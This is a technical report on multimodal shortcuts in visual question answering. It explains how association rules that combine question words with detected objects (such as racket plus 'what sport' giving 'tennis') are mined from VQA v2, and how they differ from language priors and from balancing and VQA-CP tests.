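# Multimodal shortcuts in visual question answering: answer rules that combine question words with image content

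## Visual question answering, its data and its models

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a free-form question about it in ordinary language. The model has to produce the answer, which is usually only a word or two long.

One question in VQA v2, a benchmark of human-written questions about photographs, is "What sport field is in the background?" The photograph contains a racket, but the correct answer is "soccer". *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) compares three models' answers to this question. UpDown and ViLBERT, which receive both the image and the question, answered "tennis". A question-only model answered "baseball".

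When a training question in VQA v2 contains the words "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket, the answer is nearly always "tennis". A model could get most of these questions right by checking for those two words and a racket, without working out which part of the picture the question is about, but it would get the exceptions wrong. This rule requires the picture, whereas a model could guess an answer like "baseball" from the question words alone.

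One wrong answer from UpDown or ViLBERT doesn't show that the model uses a multimodal shortcut, because it could have failed for another reason, such as a blurry background. Telling these explanations apart requires many questions, along with some knowledge of where the questions came from and what form the image takes in the model's input.

### Where the questions and answers come from

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set out the task and introduced the first large dataset for it. The dataset's 204,721 photographs came from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote three questions per photograph. The instructions asked for questions that any person could easily answer from the picture but that would stump a "smart robot" that could already name objects, recognise scenes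 and tell colours. The researchers had also piloted versions with a toddler and an alien, but the robot version produced the most varied questions. Workers saw the picture as they wrote, so their questions depended on its content.

Ten other workers then answered each question with a short phrase. About 89% of the answers are single words. About 38% of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, and another 12% have a number as the answer.

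People often disagree about the answer, so the score gives partial credit. If *n* people gave the same answer as the model, the model earns

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right)$$

The scoring procedure applies this formula to each of the ten possible groups of nine people and averages the results. An answer therefore scores 0.3 if one person gave it, 0.6 if two did, 0.9 if three did and 1 if four or more did. Before comparing answers, the procedure converts them to lower case, turns number words into digits and removes punctuation and articles. The match must then be exact, so "soccer field" scores 0 if all ten people wrote "soccer". People who could see the picture scored 83.3% on this measure in the first version of the dataset, so a model's distance from 100% overstates its distance from human performance.

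Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) built VQA v2, the second version of the dataset, to weaken language priors (the tendency to answer from the question alone). In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, they kept the questions and looked for a second picture for each one. A worker saw 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the new picture. For about 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable picture among the 24. VQA v2 has roughly 443,000 image-question pairs for training, 214,000 for validation (checking a trained model) and 453,000 for testing.

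### Models that choose from a list

Until about 2021, most VQA models picked an answer from a fixed list instead of composing one, much as an image classifier picks "cat" or "dog". This was practical because the answers were short. Agrawal and colleagues found that the 1,000 most frequent answers covered 82.67% of all answers in the training and validation data. Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, kept the 3,129 correct answers that occurred more than eight times in training, and later models reused that list. About 7% of the training questions have no correct answer on it.

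This kind of answer list also shapes what a model learns. "Tennis" and "soccer" are two of the 3,129 entries, and training raises the score of the correct entry for each example. Any input feature that correlates with the correct entry helps raise its score, even if the feature has little to do with the question.

Most of these models relied on an object detector to process images, usually Faster R-CNN. It first proposes rectangular regions that might contain an object. For each region, it then outputs a refined box and a probability for every label on a fixed list. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, trained a version on Visual Genome, a collection of densely annotated photographs, with 1,600 object labels and 400 attribute labels. They did not merge overlapping labels, so "person", "man" and "guy"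 are separate entries, as are "tree" and "trees". The object labels also include "sky" and "grass".

The detector also produces a feature vector for each region, 2,048 numbers that encode its appearance. The VQA models take in these vectors, not the labels. The labels let researchers describe the content of a picture as a set of words. When Dancette and colleagues include a racket in a rule, they mean that the detector labelled some region "racket". A rule about objects is therefore strictly a rule about detected labels. The detector makes mistakes, such as labelling a scooter as a skateboard in one of their examples, so some apparent exceptions to a rule are only detection errors.

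UpDown is the model that Anderson and colleagues built on these region vectors, and it won the 2017 VQA Challenge. It turns the question into a vector *q*, uses *q* to decide how much weight each region should get, and adds up the weighted regions into a single image vector *v̂*. It then transforms both vectors and multiplies them number by number,

$$h = f_q(q) \circ f_v(\hat{v})$$

and computes a score for each of the 3,129 answers from *h*. Because of the multiplication, the effect of a racket on the score for "tennis" can depend on whether the question is about sport. A rule that joins question words to an object needs just that kind of dependence, so UpDown has no trouble representing one.

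*ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) adds pretraining, which is training on other data before training on the benchmark. It extends the language model BERT to two parallel streams, one for words and one for detected image regions, with layers in which each stream uses information from the other. Lu and colleagues pretrained the model on about 3.1 million captioned web images to fill in hidden words and regions and to predict whether a caption belonged to an image. They then trained it further on VQA v2, with the same number of possible answers.

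*LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) uses one encoder for the words, one for 36 detected objects and a third that combines the two. Its pretraining data held 9.18 million image-sentence pairs but only 180,000 different images, and the sentences included VQA v2 questions from the training and development portions. Anyone who tests LXMERT on validation questions therefore has to make sure that pretraining did not include them.

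To build a question-only model, researchers remove the image input from a VQA model and train the rest on the questions and answers. They use it mainly to measure how many questions a model can answer correctly from the wording alone. Its answer of "baseball" in the opening example fits the data, since Goyal and colleagues found that baseball had slightly overtaken tennis among the answers to "what sport" questions in VQA v2.

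### Current vision-language models

Unlike all of these models, a current vision-language model (a large pretrained model that takes images and text and produces text) has no list of answers. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a change from classification to generation. The model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens before it. It can answer "soccer" or "That looks like a soccer pitch", or add that the racket in front is irrelevant. The exact-match scoring of VQA v2 works for the first answer but not the other two, so a low score may reflect phrasing rather than a mistake about the picture.

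Developers now also pretrain models on far more image and text data from the web than the 3.1 million captions used for ViLBERT, and researchers often test the finished model on a benchmark without first training it on that benchmark. VQA v2 is no longer the main benchmark. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), for example, reports results on mathematics with diagrams (MathVista) and document reading (DocVQA).

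UpDown learned its answers from VQA v2, so it may well have learned the racket rule from a regularity in that dataset. A model that never trained on VQA v2 could not have picked up the dataset's own quirks, but it may still have learned to link rackets with tennis from web photographs, where the two also appear together. There is less published evidence on such models, at least for the earlier years. As late as 2023, Ma and colleagues noted that research on robustness in VQA had paid little attention to models that generate their answers.

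### Shortcuts, and tests that can expose them

This report uses "shortcut" in the technical sense given in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A decision rule is whatever relation between input and output a trained model implements. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails on different data, where the intended way of solving the task would still succeed.

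In a toy example, researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by at least three rules: using shape, using position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape.

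The first of those tests is in-distribution, meaning its examples follow the same statistics as the training data, usually because both come from one collection split at random. The second is an out-of-distribution test, whose examples follow different statistics. The three rules earn the same score on an in-distribution test, so researchers can't tell from that score which rule the network has learned. An out-of-distribution test can reveal the rule only if it varies the feature the network relies on. Pictures with stars and moons of random size would expose a network that counts white pixels, but might not affect one that uses position.

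Whether a model uses a shortcut also depends on its design. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in a picture. Showing that a given model uses a shortcut therefore requires evidence beyond the pattern in the data that makes the shortcut possible.

Real photographs contain many correlations that a model can use as shortcuts. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier that has learned to detect grass will recognise most cows but miss one on a beach. This correlation reflects where cows are found, not a mistake in data collection. Geirhos and colleagues therefore doubt that larger datasets alone will solve the problem, which is relevant to models with web-scale pretraining.

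The ordinary VQA v2 score comes from an in-distribution test. The training, validation and test sets follow the corresponding COCO splits, and Ma and colleagues count the resulting similarity between them among the benchmark's weaknesses. A rule that answers "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image shows a racket works about as well on the validation questions as on the training questions, so a model gets credit for following it. The question about the soccer field is also in the validation set, but exceptions like it are too rare to lower the average much. To see their effect, researchers have to gather them into a separate test or change the images so that the usual combinations no longer hold.

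Two parts of the definition, the "intended" solution and the training data, are harder to apply to VQA than to the example of stars and moons. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that the intended solution depends on the observer, and people can disagree about whether it includes a link as sensible as the one between rackets and tennis. For UpDown, anyone can compare the statistics of a test with those of the VQA v2 training set. When a vision-language model's developer has not published its training data, nobody outside the company can make this comparison, so calling a test "out-of-distribution" is a guess about what the training data contained.

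## How a rule joins question words to objects in the image

To look for patterns like the racket one across a whole dataset, Dancette and colleagues needed a form that a program could search for. They used association rules, a standard format in data mining. In this format the racket pattern reads

$$\{\text{what},\ \text{sport},\ \text{racket}^V\} \rightarrow \text{tennis}$$

The set before the arrow, called the antecedent, lists the question words and image objects that must all be present for the rule to apply. The rule's answer comes after the arrow. The superscript V marks an object that the detector found in the image, so racketⱽ is a different condition from the word "racket" in the question.

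A rule applies only when all its conditions are met. The words "what sport" allow many answers, and a racket in the picture doesn't show whether the question is about the game, the player's shirt or the weather. The same object can lead to a different answer when the question words change, as in another mined rule, {holding, this, what, racketⱽ} → tennis racket. An antecedent may also contain only words, as in {what, color, plant} → green, or only objects.

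### Support and confidence

Two numbers describe how a rule fits a dataset. Let *Tᵢ* be the set of question words and detected objects in example *i*, and *aᵢ* its correct answer. A rule *X* → *a* matches the example if *Tᵢ* contains everything in *X*. The rule's support is the number of matches,

$$s(X) = |\{i : X \subseteq T_i\}|$$

and its confidence is the share of those matches on which its answer is correct:

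$$c(X \rightarrow a) = \frac{|\{i : X \subseteq T_i \text{ and } a_i = a\}|}{|\{i : X \subseteq T_i\}|}$$

A rule that matches 40 examples and is right on 30 of them has support 40 and confidence 75%. The other ten examples are its counterexamples. Confidence is stricter than the usual VQA score because it gives no partial credit. During mining, the only correct answer for each example is the most common of the ten answers people gave.

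In data mining, support is classically defined as the share of all records that contain both the antecedent and the answer, so only correct matches count. Dancette and colleagues instead count every example that matches the antecedent, whether or not the rule's answer is correct. Multiplying their support by the confidence gives the number of correct matches, which is 30 in the example above.

### Mining the rules

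The procedure first turns each training example into a binary vector with one position for each of about 13,000 question words, 1,600 object labels and 3,000 answers. Suppose the question is "What sport is this?", the detector finds a racket and a net, and the answer is "tennis". The vector then has a 1 for each of the four words, the two objects and the answer, and a 0 everywhere else.

In *detect shortcuts*, the code that Dancette and colleagues released, an object counts as present if the detector gave its label a score of at least 0.5. The code also drops training examples whose answer is not among the 3,000 most frequent. That probably explains why the paper's figure is about 413,000 training examples when VQA v2 has roughly 443,000.

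The next step is to find frequent itemsets, which are sets of items that occur together in at least some minimum number of examples. An item is anything that has its own position in the vector. About 17,600 items can form roughly four quadrillion sets of four, far too many to check one by one. A search program can skip nearly all of them, because adding an item to a set can never make the set more frequent. If "sport" and toiletⱽ hardly ever occur together, no larger set that contains both can be frequent. Dancette and colleagues used the program from *GMiner* (Chon, Hwang and Kim, 2018), which runs this kind of search on graphics processors. Their code limits an itemset to five items.

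The code then turns itemsets into rules. It discards every itemset that contains no answer and removes the answer from each of the others, leaving an antecedent of at most four conditions. For example, {what, sport, racketⱽ, tennis} becomes the rule {what, sport, racketⱽ} → tennis. GMiner has already counted how often the full itemset and the antecedent occur, so the code can compute the rule's confidence by dividing the first count by the second.

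Many of these rules are weak or redundant, and three filters remove them:

- **Low confidence.** A rule goes if it is right on fewer than 30% of its training matches.
- **Same antecedent, different answers.** Only the answer with the highest confidence stays. If {is, there} → yes has a confidence of 70% and {is, there} → no has 30%, the rule with "no" goes.
- **A longer rule that does worse.** A rule goes if a shorter one gives the same answer with higher confidence and needs only some of the same conditions. If adding "cat" to {is, there} → yes lowers the confidence from 70% to 60%, the version with "cat" goes.

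### The procedure on ten invented examples

Ten made-up examples are enough to run the whole procedure by hand. The table includes only the words "sport" and "color" and the objects rackets and grass. It leaves out "what" because every question in the table contains it.

| Example | Question word | Objects | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sport | racketⱽ | tennis |
| 2 | sport | racketⱽ | tennis |
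| 3 | sport | racketⱽ, grassⱽ | tennis |
| 4 | sport | racketⱽ, grassⱽ | tennis |
| 5 | sport | racketⱽ, grassⱽ | soccer |
| 6 | sport | grassⱽ | soccer |
| 7 | sport | grassⱽ | soccer |
| 8 | sport | none | baseball |
| 9 | color | grassⱽ | green |
| 10 | color | racketⱽ, grassⱽ | green |

If the minimum is two, an itemset, including its answer, must occur in at least two examples. "Baseball" occurs only once, so no rule can give that answer. The itemset {sport, racketⱽ, soccer} occurs only in example 5, so it gives no rule either. Thirteen itemsets with an answer and at least one condition reach the minimum, and each gives one candidate rule.

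| Antecedent | Answer | Correct / matches | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {sport} | tennis | 4 / 8 | 50% | stays |
| {sport} | soccer | 3 / 8 | 38% | goes: "tennis" does better |
| {racketⱽ} | tennis | 4 / 6 | 67% | stays |
| {grassⱽ} | soccer | 3 / 7 | 43% | stays |
| {grassⱽ} | tennis | 2 / 7 | 29% | goes: below 30% |
| {grassⱽ} | green | 2 / 7 | 29% | goes: below 30% |
| {color} | green | 2 / 2 | 100% | stays |
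| {sport, racketⱽ} | tennis | 4 / 5 | 80% | stays |
| {sport, grassⱽ} | soccer | 3 / 5 | 60% | stays |
| {sport, grassⱽ} | tennis | 2 / 5 | 40% | goes: "soccer" does better |
| {racketⱽ, grassⱽ} | tennis | 2 / 4 | 50% | goes: {racketⱽ} has 67% |
| {color, grassⱽ} | green | 2 / 2 | 100% | tie with {color} |
| {sport, racketⱽ, grassⱽ} | tennis | 2 / 3 | 67% | goes: {sport, racketⱽ} has 80% |

"Tennis" is the right answer to half of the questions that contain the word "sport" and to two-thirds of the questions whose image contains a racket. It is right for 80% of the questions that meet both conditions, so the combined rule is kept along with the two shorter ones. The only counterexample to the combined rule is example 5, where someone might be asking about a soccer field behind a tennis player. Adding grass to the rule doesn't help, because the image in example 5 also contains grass.

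The filter differs slightly between the paper and the code, and this affects the tie between {color} and {color, grassⱽ}. In the paper, the filter removes a longer rule only if its confidence is lower than the shorter rule's, so both rules would stay. The code also removes the longer rule when the confidences are equal.

A second difference in the same filter is that the code compares each rule only with rules exactly one condition shorter. A three-condition rule can therefore pass the filter even when a one-condition rule with the same answer beats it, a problem noted in a code comment. This inflates the number of rules but doesn't change which answers they give for an example, since a shorter rule with the same answer matches whenever the longer one does.

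### What the minimum support applies to

Dancette and colleagues set the minimum support at 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ of the training examples, which they say is about eight examples. If support means the number of examples that match a rule's antecedent, a rule that matched eight examples and gave the correct answer for three would seem to pass, with a confidence of 38%.

The code instead attaches the answer to each example before it runs GMiner, so the minimum support applies to the antecedent and the answer together. A rule must be *right* on about eight training examples. A rule that is always right needs to match only eight examples, but one with a confidence of 30% needs to match about 27. The threshold follows the classical definition of support, although the support that the code stores for each rule counts the antecedent alone.

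Some published numbers are also hard to reconcile with the antecedent-only definition. In a table of rules that agree closely with models' answers, Dancette and colleagues list {taken, where, toiletⱽ} → bathroom with a training confidence of 85.2% and a support of 22. No whole number of correct answers out of 22 gives 85.2%, but 23 out of 27 does. Several other training supports in the table show the same pattern, so they look more like slightly low counts of correct matches than counts of all matches. The table's validation figures, however, fit the definition.

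### The tennis rule in VQA v2

The figures for the rule {what, sport, racketⱽ} → tennis fit the antecedent-only definition. The antecedent matches 667 training examples, and "tennis" is correct for 654 of them (98.05%), leaving 13 counterexamples. In the validation set, which played no part in finding the rule, the antecedent matches 291 examples, and the rule is right on 288 of them, a confidence of 98.97%. The question about the soccer field is one of the three it gets wrong.

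However, the rule's 667 matches are only about 0.16% of the training examples. A model that followed only this rule could answer almost none of the questions in VQA v2, so the rule matters mainly as one of many such rules.

### What a rule cannot express

An antecedent is an unordered set of words. "Is the man behind the horse?" and "Is the horse behind the man?" contain the same words, so if the detected objects are also the same, any rule that matches one question matches the other. The set also doesn't record which words belong together. The rule {what, color, is, snow} → white has a confidence of 95.65% on 92 validation matches, but it also matches a question about the color of a pink snow suit.

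The image side of a rule is just as coarse. It omits an object's position and its relation to other objects, so racketⱽ is present whether a player is swinging the racket or it is leaning against a fence. A rule also doesn't specify which part of the picture the question refers to. In a similar failure from the supplement by Dancette and colleagues, the rule's answer is the sport a man is doing, but the question is about his clothes, a basketball outfit.

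A rule also cannot count objects. The vector records only whether the detector found at least one giraffe, so {how, many, giraffeⱽ} can lead to only one answer, however many giraffes there are.

A rule's conditions can only require a word or object to be present, so the tennis rule can't be corrected by adding "unless the question contains 'background'". The format only allows a separate rule with "background" among its conditions and "soccer" as its answer, and that rule is kept only if enough training examples support it.

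A trained network isn't bound by these limits. UpDown uses appearance features, so it could link a particular shade of court to "tennis" without any label for that shade, and mining won't find that pattern. Dancette and colleagues searched only for short rules about words and objects because they thought models often use them, so the result is not a full inventory of the shortcuts in VQA v2.

### Rules mined from a model's own answers

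Two years earlier, in *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models*, Manjunatha, Saini and Davis (2019) had mined a trained model's behaviour for rules that combine question words with image content. For each question in the VQA v2 validation set, they recorded the model's predicted answer instead of the correct one, and the part of the image the model attended to instead of a list of detected objects.

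The model was a simple network by Kazemi and Elqursh that chooses among 3,000 answers. It computes attention maps, which are 14 by 14 grids of weights that determine how much each part of the picture contributes. Manjunatha and colleagues took the second map and found the smallest box that held at least 30% of the total weight. They kept the box small to exclude distracting parts of the picture.

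To name what was in each box, they cut 300,000 patches out of COCO training pictures, using existing annotations of objects and background material, and computed image features for each patch. A clustering algorithm sorted the patches by similarity into 1,250 groups, each serving as a "visual word". Some groups contain a single kind of object, such as zebras. Others are closer to scenes, such as people eating or cats standing on toilets. Each box received the visual word whose group it resembled most.

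Every record therefore held the question words, one visual word and the model's answer. GMiner found the frequent itemsets, and Apriori, an older rule-mining algorithm, turned them into rules with a confidence of more than 20%, unless the researchers specified another threshold. They reported each rule's support as a fraction of all 214,354 validation questions. Multiplying the support by that total gives a whole number, and dividing this number by the confidence gives the number of questions that matched the rule's antecedent.

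| Question words | Attended patch | Model's answer | Support (× 10⁻⁵) | Answer given / matches | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| how, many, leg | giraffe | 4 | 2.33 | 5 / 15 | 0.33 |
| how, many, burner | stove | 4 | 3.73 | 8 / 21 | 0.38 |
| how, many, letter | stop sign | 4 | 2.33 | 5 / 7 | 0.71 |
| what, brand | laptop | Dell | 9.33 | 20 / 49 | 0.41 |
| what, brand | tennis | Wilson | 5.60 | 12 / 21 | 0.57 |
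| what, brand | motorbike | Harley Davidson | 4.20 | 9 / 24 | 0.38 |
| what, brand | toothbrushes or scissors | Colgate | 3.27 | 7 / 12 | 0.58 |

In the brand rules, the words "what" and "brand" stay the same, and the model's typical answer changes with the image patch. The Colgate rule has an odd patch because the clustering put toothbrushes and scissors into one group. Manjunatha and colleagues list such inaccurate groups among the method's limitations. They add that rules about color are hard to find because the network that computed the image features is somewhat insensitive to color.

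Manjunatha and colleagues conclude that the model "seems to have learned" that giraffes have four legs and stoves four burners. The counts give this modest support at best. The model answered "4" in only 5 of the 15 cases where the question was about legs and it attended to a giraffe. The researchers also found 33 validation questions containing "how", "many" and "burners". The model most often answered "4" to these, but some questions, such as "How many burners are turned on?", led to other answers.

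### A pattern in the data or a pattern in the answers

Rules like the Colgate one and the tennis one have the same form, but their confidences measure different things. Among the examples a rule matches, Dancette and colleagues measure how often the rule's answer is the correct answer, while Manjunatha and colleagues measure how often it is the model's answer, even when the model is wrong.

Dancette and colleagues could compute the confidence of a dataset rule before anyone trained a model, because it does not depend on whether a model uses the rule.

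A rule mined from a model's answers describes the model's behavior but doesn't explain it. A model that worked out every answer properly and never made a mistake would answer "tennis" to 288 of the 291 validation questions that match the tennis rule. Mining its answers would therefore turn up the rule with a confidence of almost 99%. A model that only followed the rule would reach 100%. The two models differ on just three questions, so high confidence alone can't distinguish them. The burner rule has the same weakness. Manjunatha and colleagues note that the model's answers resembled the distribution of the correct ones, and a model that counted burners would produce much the same pattern.

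The rules also differ in their image conditions. A dataset rule that includes a racket applies whenever the detector found one anywhere in the picture. Manjunatha and colleagues assume that the model attends to exactly one part of the image, and their rules apply only if that part is a particular kind of patch. This ties a rule more closely to what the model did, but the same picture could fall under a different rule if another model attended elsewhere.

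Their results for "What is he doing?" and "What is she doing?" show why it helps to have both kinds of rule. For questions with the word "man", they found rules leading to surfing, skateboarding, snowboarding and playing Wii, depending on the patch. For "woman", they found only texting, based on four answers out of ten matches. They suspect that this reflects a skew in the COCO photographs. The model's answers alone can't confirm that, because a model may exaggerate a mild skew in its training data. Checking would require looking at the correct answers for training examples that match the same antecedents.

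Dancette and colleagues also object that Manjunatha and colleagues extracted their rules from the validation set and used them mainly for qualitative purposes. A rule supported by five answers out of 15 could partly reflect chance, and there was no second set of questions to test it on. Extracting rules from the training answers leaves the validation questions available for that test.

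## How these rules differ from answers guessed from the question alone

A model can answer "tennis" to "What sport is this?" without a picture, because tennis is a common answer to such questions. In the first version of the VQA dataset, Goyal and colleagues found, it was correct for 41% of the questions that began with "What sport is". A model that relies on a language prior follows the probability of each answer given the question alone,

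$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

so it gives the same answer whatever the picture contains. The confidence of the racket rule estimates a different probability,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{some question words, some objects})$$

and a model that follows the rule can change its answer when the picture changes.

Suppose 1,000 training questions contain the words "what" and "sport", and "tennis" is the correct answer to 360 of them. The picture contains a racket for 350 of the questions, and "tennis" is correct for 343 of those and for 17 of the other 650. A model that always answers "tennis" is right 36% of the time. A model that answers "tennis" only when it detects a racket is right 98% of the time when it gives that answer, and it can give other answers to the remaining questions.

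### Rules with only words or only objects

The rule {what, color, is, snow} → white expresses a language prior, so a model could follow it without the image. Dancette and colleagues report that the rule matches 95 training examples and is right on about 91% of them. It does well because snow is nearly always white.

Dancette and colleagues also found a rule that ignores the question and uses only objects in the image, {frisbeeⱽ, treeⱽ, handⱽ, capⱽ} → yes. "Yes" is the most common answer in VQA v2, so it is a reasonable guess for a park scene, but the rule also gives "yes" to "What color is the frisbee?" They note that object-only rules usually predict less well because they leave out the first words of the question, which indicate whether the answer should be a color, a number, or yes or no.

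Language priors can be quite specific. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) separates the question type, meaning the first few words, from the keywords in the rest of the question. "What color" on its own suggests white or black, while "what color" with "banana" suggests yellow. Both are guesses from the question alone. The paper also lists three kinds of shortcut that combine an object in the picture with the question type, a keyword or both. In one example, the question asks about the material of the wall behind a bed, but the picture also contains a chair, and a model might give the usual material of chairs.

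### What question-only models reveal

Some questions in the original dataset could be answered without the picture or most of the wording. Answering "yes" to every question that began with "Do you see a" scored 87%. The workers who wrote the questions could see the picture, so they tended to ask, for example, whether there was a clock tower only when there was one.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports two question-only baselines on VQA v2. Giving the most common training answer for each question type, which is set by the question's opening phrase, scored 32.06%. A neural network that read the whole question scored 43.01%, so the words after the opening phrase added about 11 points.

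These scores show how many questions a model could answer correctly from the wording alone. But a model that is also given the image might answer those questions correctly by using it. To find out whether such a model relies on the wording, researchers need questions for which the wording and the image lead to different answers.

### Balanced pairs

VQA v2 serves this purpose by pairing photographs that have different answers to the same question. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had earlier tried the idea on yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes. Nearly every question in its dataset has the answer "yes" for one scene and "no" for a closely related one. Workers could edit a clip-art scene until the answer changed. Goyal and colleagues couldn't do that with photographs, so their workers searched among similar ones.

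A question-only model must give the same answer to both halves of a pair, so it gets at least one wrong. Each question is balanced separately because an even spread of answers across the whole dataset wouldn't be enough. In the original data, "yes" was correct for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock", and "no" for 69% of those starting "Is the man standing". These two groups could cancel out in the overall count, but a model could still guess most of the answers from the wording. After balancing, the entropy of the answers within each question type, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose by 56% on average.

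Goyal and colleagues then compared models on the original and balanced data. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge, uses both the picture and the question.

| Accuracy (%) | Original training and validation data | Original training, balanced validation | Balanced training and validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Question-only model | 48.21 | 41.40 | 43.01 |
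| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 59.14 |

The question-only model lost about five points even with roughly twice as much training data. MCB's lead over it grew from 12 points to 16. Both models did worse when trained on the original data and tested on the balanced questions, which suggests that MCB had also learned language priors.

The balancing is incomplete. Agrawal and colleagues' question-only network still scored 67.95% on yes-or-no questions in VQA v2, well above the 50% or so expected with perfect pairs. This is partly because many questions have no second picture, and in about 9% of cases the new answer matched the old one. Partial credit for answers that only some people gave probably also raises the score.

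A pair for the question "What sport is this?" might show a tennis player in one photograph and a baseball player in the other. The racket rule applies only to the first photograph, where it gives the right answer. For the second, another rule can link "what", "sport" and a bat to "baseball". A model that follows these two rules answers correctly for both photographs only by checking for words and objects.

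The arithmetic of the invented count explains why. The share of "what sport" questions with the answer "tennis" is an average over pictures with and without rackets:

$$P(\text{tennis} \mid \text{what sport}) = 0.35 \times \frac{343}{350} + 0.65 \times \frac{17}{650} = 0.36$$

Suppose balancing adds enough pictures of other sports to halve the share of pictures with a racket, from 35% to 17.5%. If nothing else changes, "tennis" drops from 36% to about 19% of the answers. The language prior is much weaker, but "tennis" is still correct for 98% of the questions with a racket, because the new pictures don't contain one. The real racket rule is consistent with this, since its 98% confidence was measured on VQA v2, after the balancing.

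Balancing weakens some rules that combine words and objects. The second picture for "What color is the banana?" has to contain a banana, or the question wouldn't make sense. If the worker finds a green one, the rule {what, color, banana, bananaⱽ} → yellow gains a counterexample. A pair counts against a rule only when the answer changes and the rule's objects appear in both pictures. For this question, though, workers typically found no suitable second picture.

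### Changing the answers between training and test

The training and validation questions in VQA v2 still have similar statistics, so any remaining language priors are useful in both. VQA-CP (Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors) removes that similarity without adding questions or photographs.

Agrawal and colleagues merged the training and validation sets of VQA v2 and grouped the questions by question type and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into the same group if the answer to both is "white". The same question about a black dog goes into a different group. They then assigned each group to either training or test, choosing the groups so that the words and answers in the test would also occur in training. About 438,000 questions went into training and 220,000 into the test.

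As a result, an answer that was correct for a question type in training is never correct for that type in the test. In the split made from the first version of VQA, the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Giving the most popular training answer for each question type scored 8.76% on VQA-CP v2, down from 32.06%. This method would have scored zero if the ten people who answered each question had always agreed. The question-only network dropped from 43.01% to 15.95%.

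Suppose the group with "what sport is" and "tennis" goes into training. A model can learn the racket rule there as easily as before. The "what sport is" questions in the test come with skis, bats and surfboards, so the rule doesn't apply to them. The model may well get these questions wrong, but not because of the racket rule. Only a question about sport with a racket in the picture and an answer other than "tennis" could show that the model relies on the rule. The two sets together contain only 16 such counterexamples, and reshuffling can't produce more.

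A rule that combines question words with image content can even answer test questions correctly. "What sport is he playing?" and "What kind of sport is he playing?" belong to different question types, so the tennis questions of one type may be in the training set and those of the other in the test set. A rule that answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket is right on both.

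Dancette and colleagues built a simple classifier that chooses an answer by a vote among the mined rules that match. It scored about 22.5% on VQA-CP v2, against 15.95% for the question-only network. An image-only model scored 19.31%, not far below its 23.70% on VQA v2. Both results fit the design of VQA-CP, since Agrawal and colleagues deliberately changed the answers for each question type but left the distribution of images alone. A question-only model's low score on VQA-CP is therefore not evidence that the links between objects and answers are also gone. The same limit applies to methods against language priors that researchers tested only on VQA-CP.

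### How much the object adds

So far, a rule has counted as multimodal if its antecedent contains both a word and an object. This criterion depends only on the rule's form, so it can include rules in which the object contributes little to predicting the answer.

Data miners measure the contribution of extra conditions with a quantity called improvement. It goes back to Bayardo, Agrawal and Gunopulos (2000), in *Constraint-Based Rule Mining in Large, Dense Databases*. Their IBM patent, *System and method for constraint-based rule mining in large, dense data-sets*, describes the same idea as a "minimum gap": a rule must beat every one of its simplifications by a set amount of confidence. In the notation used for the mined rules,

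$$\text{improvement}(X \rightarrow a) = c(X \rightarrow a) - \max_{X' \subsetneq X} c(X' \rightarrow a)$$

where *X'* runs over every antecedent that keeps only some of the conditions in *X*. It may also be empty, in which case the confidence is just the share of all examples with that answer. This comparison matters because a confidence can sound high and still be worse than no rule at all. Zaki and Meira, in *Data Mining and Machine Learning*, give the example of a rule with 60% confidence for an outcome that already occurs in 67% of the records.

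The table applies the measure to the invented tennis counts and to a second invented set, about bananas. Each phrase counts as a single condition.

| | "what sport" → tennis | "what color banana" → yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Object alone | 600 of 3,000 (20%) | 240 of 1,200 (20%) |
| Words and object | 343 of 350 (98%) | 123 of 150 (82%) |
| Improvement | 62 points | 2 points |

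Both rules in the third row have the form of a multimodal rule, but only the tennis rule needs the image. A model without the image could answer "yellow" to every question about the color of a banana and do almost as well as a model that checked the image for a banana. With 150 matches, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Dancette and colleagues' filter for longer rules would keep both, since it amounts to a minimum gap of zero. According to the patent, that is too lenient for data in which many items occur often, because there are an overwhelming number of ways to improve almost any rule slightly by adding conditions. Some of the mined rules that contain a word and an object therefore don't really depend on both.

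Improvement has its own drawback here, because it can be close to zero even for a rule that depends on the image. For example, adding the word "this" to the racket rule may give almost no improvement, since {what, sport, racketⱽ} does just as well, but the longer rule still depends on the racket. A better way to test whether a rule depends on the image is to compare the full rule with the best version that contains only words. Whether it depends on the question can be tested separately, using the best version that contains only objects.

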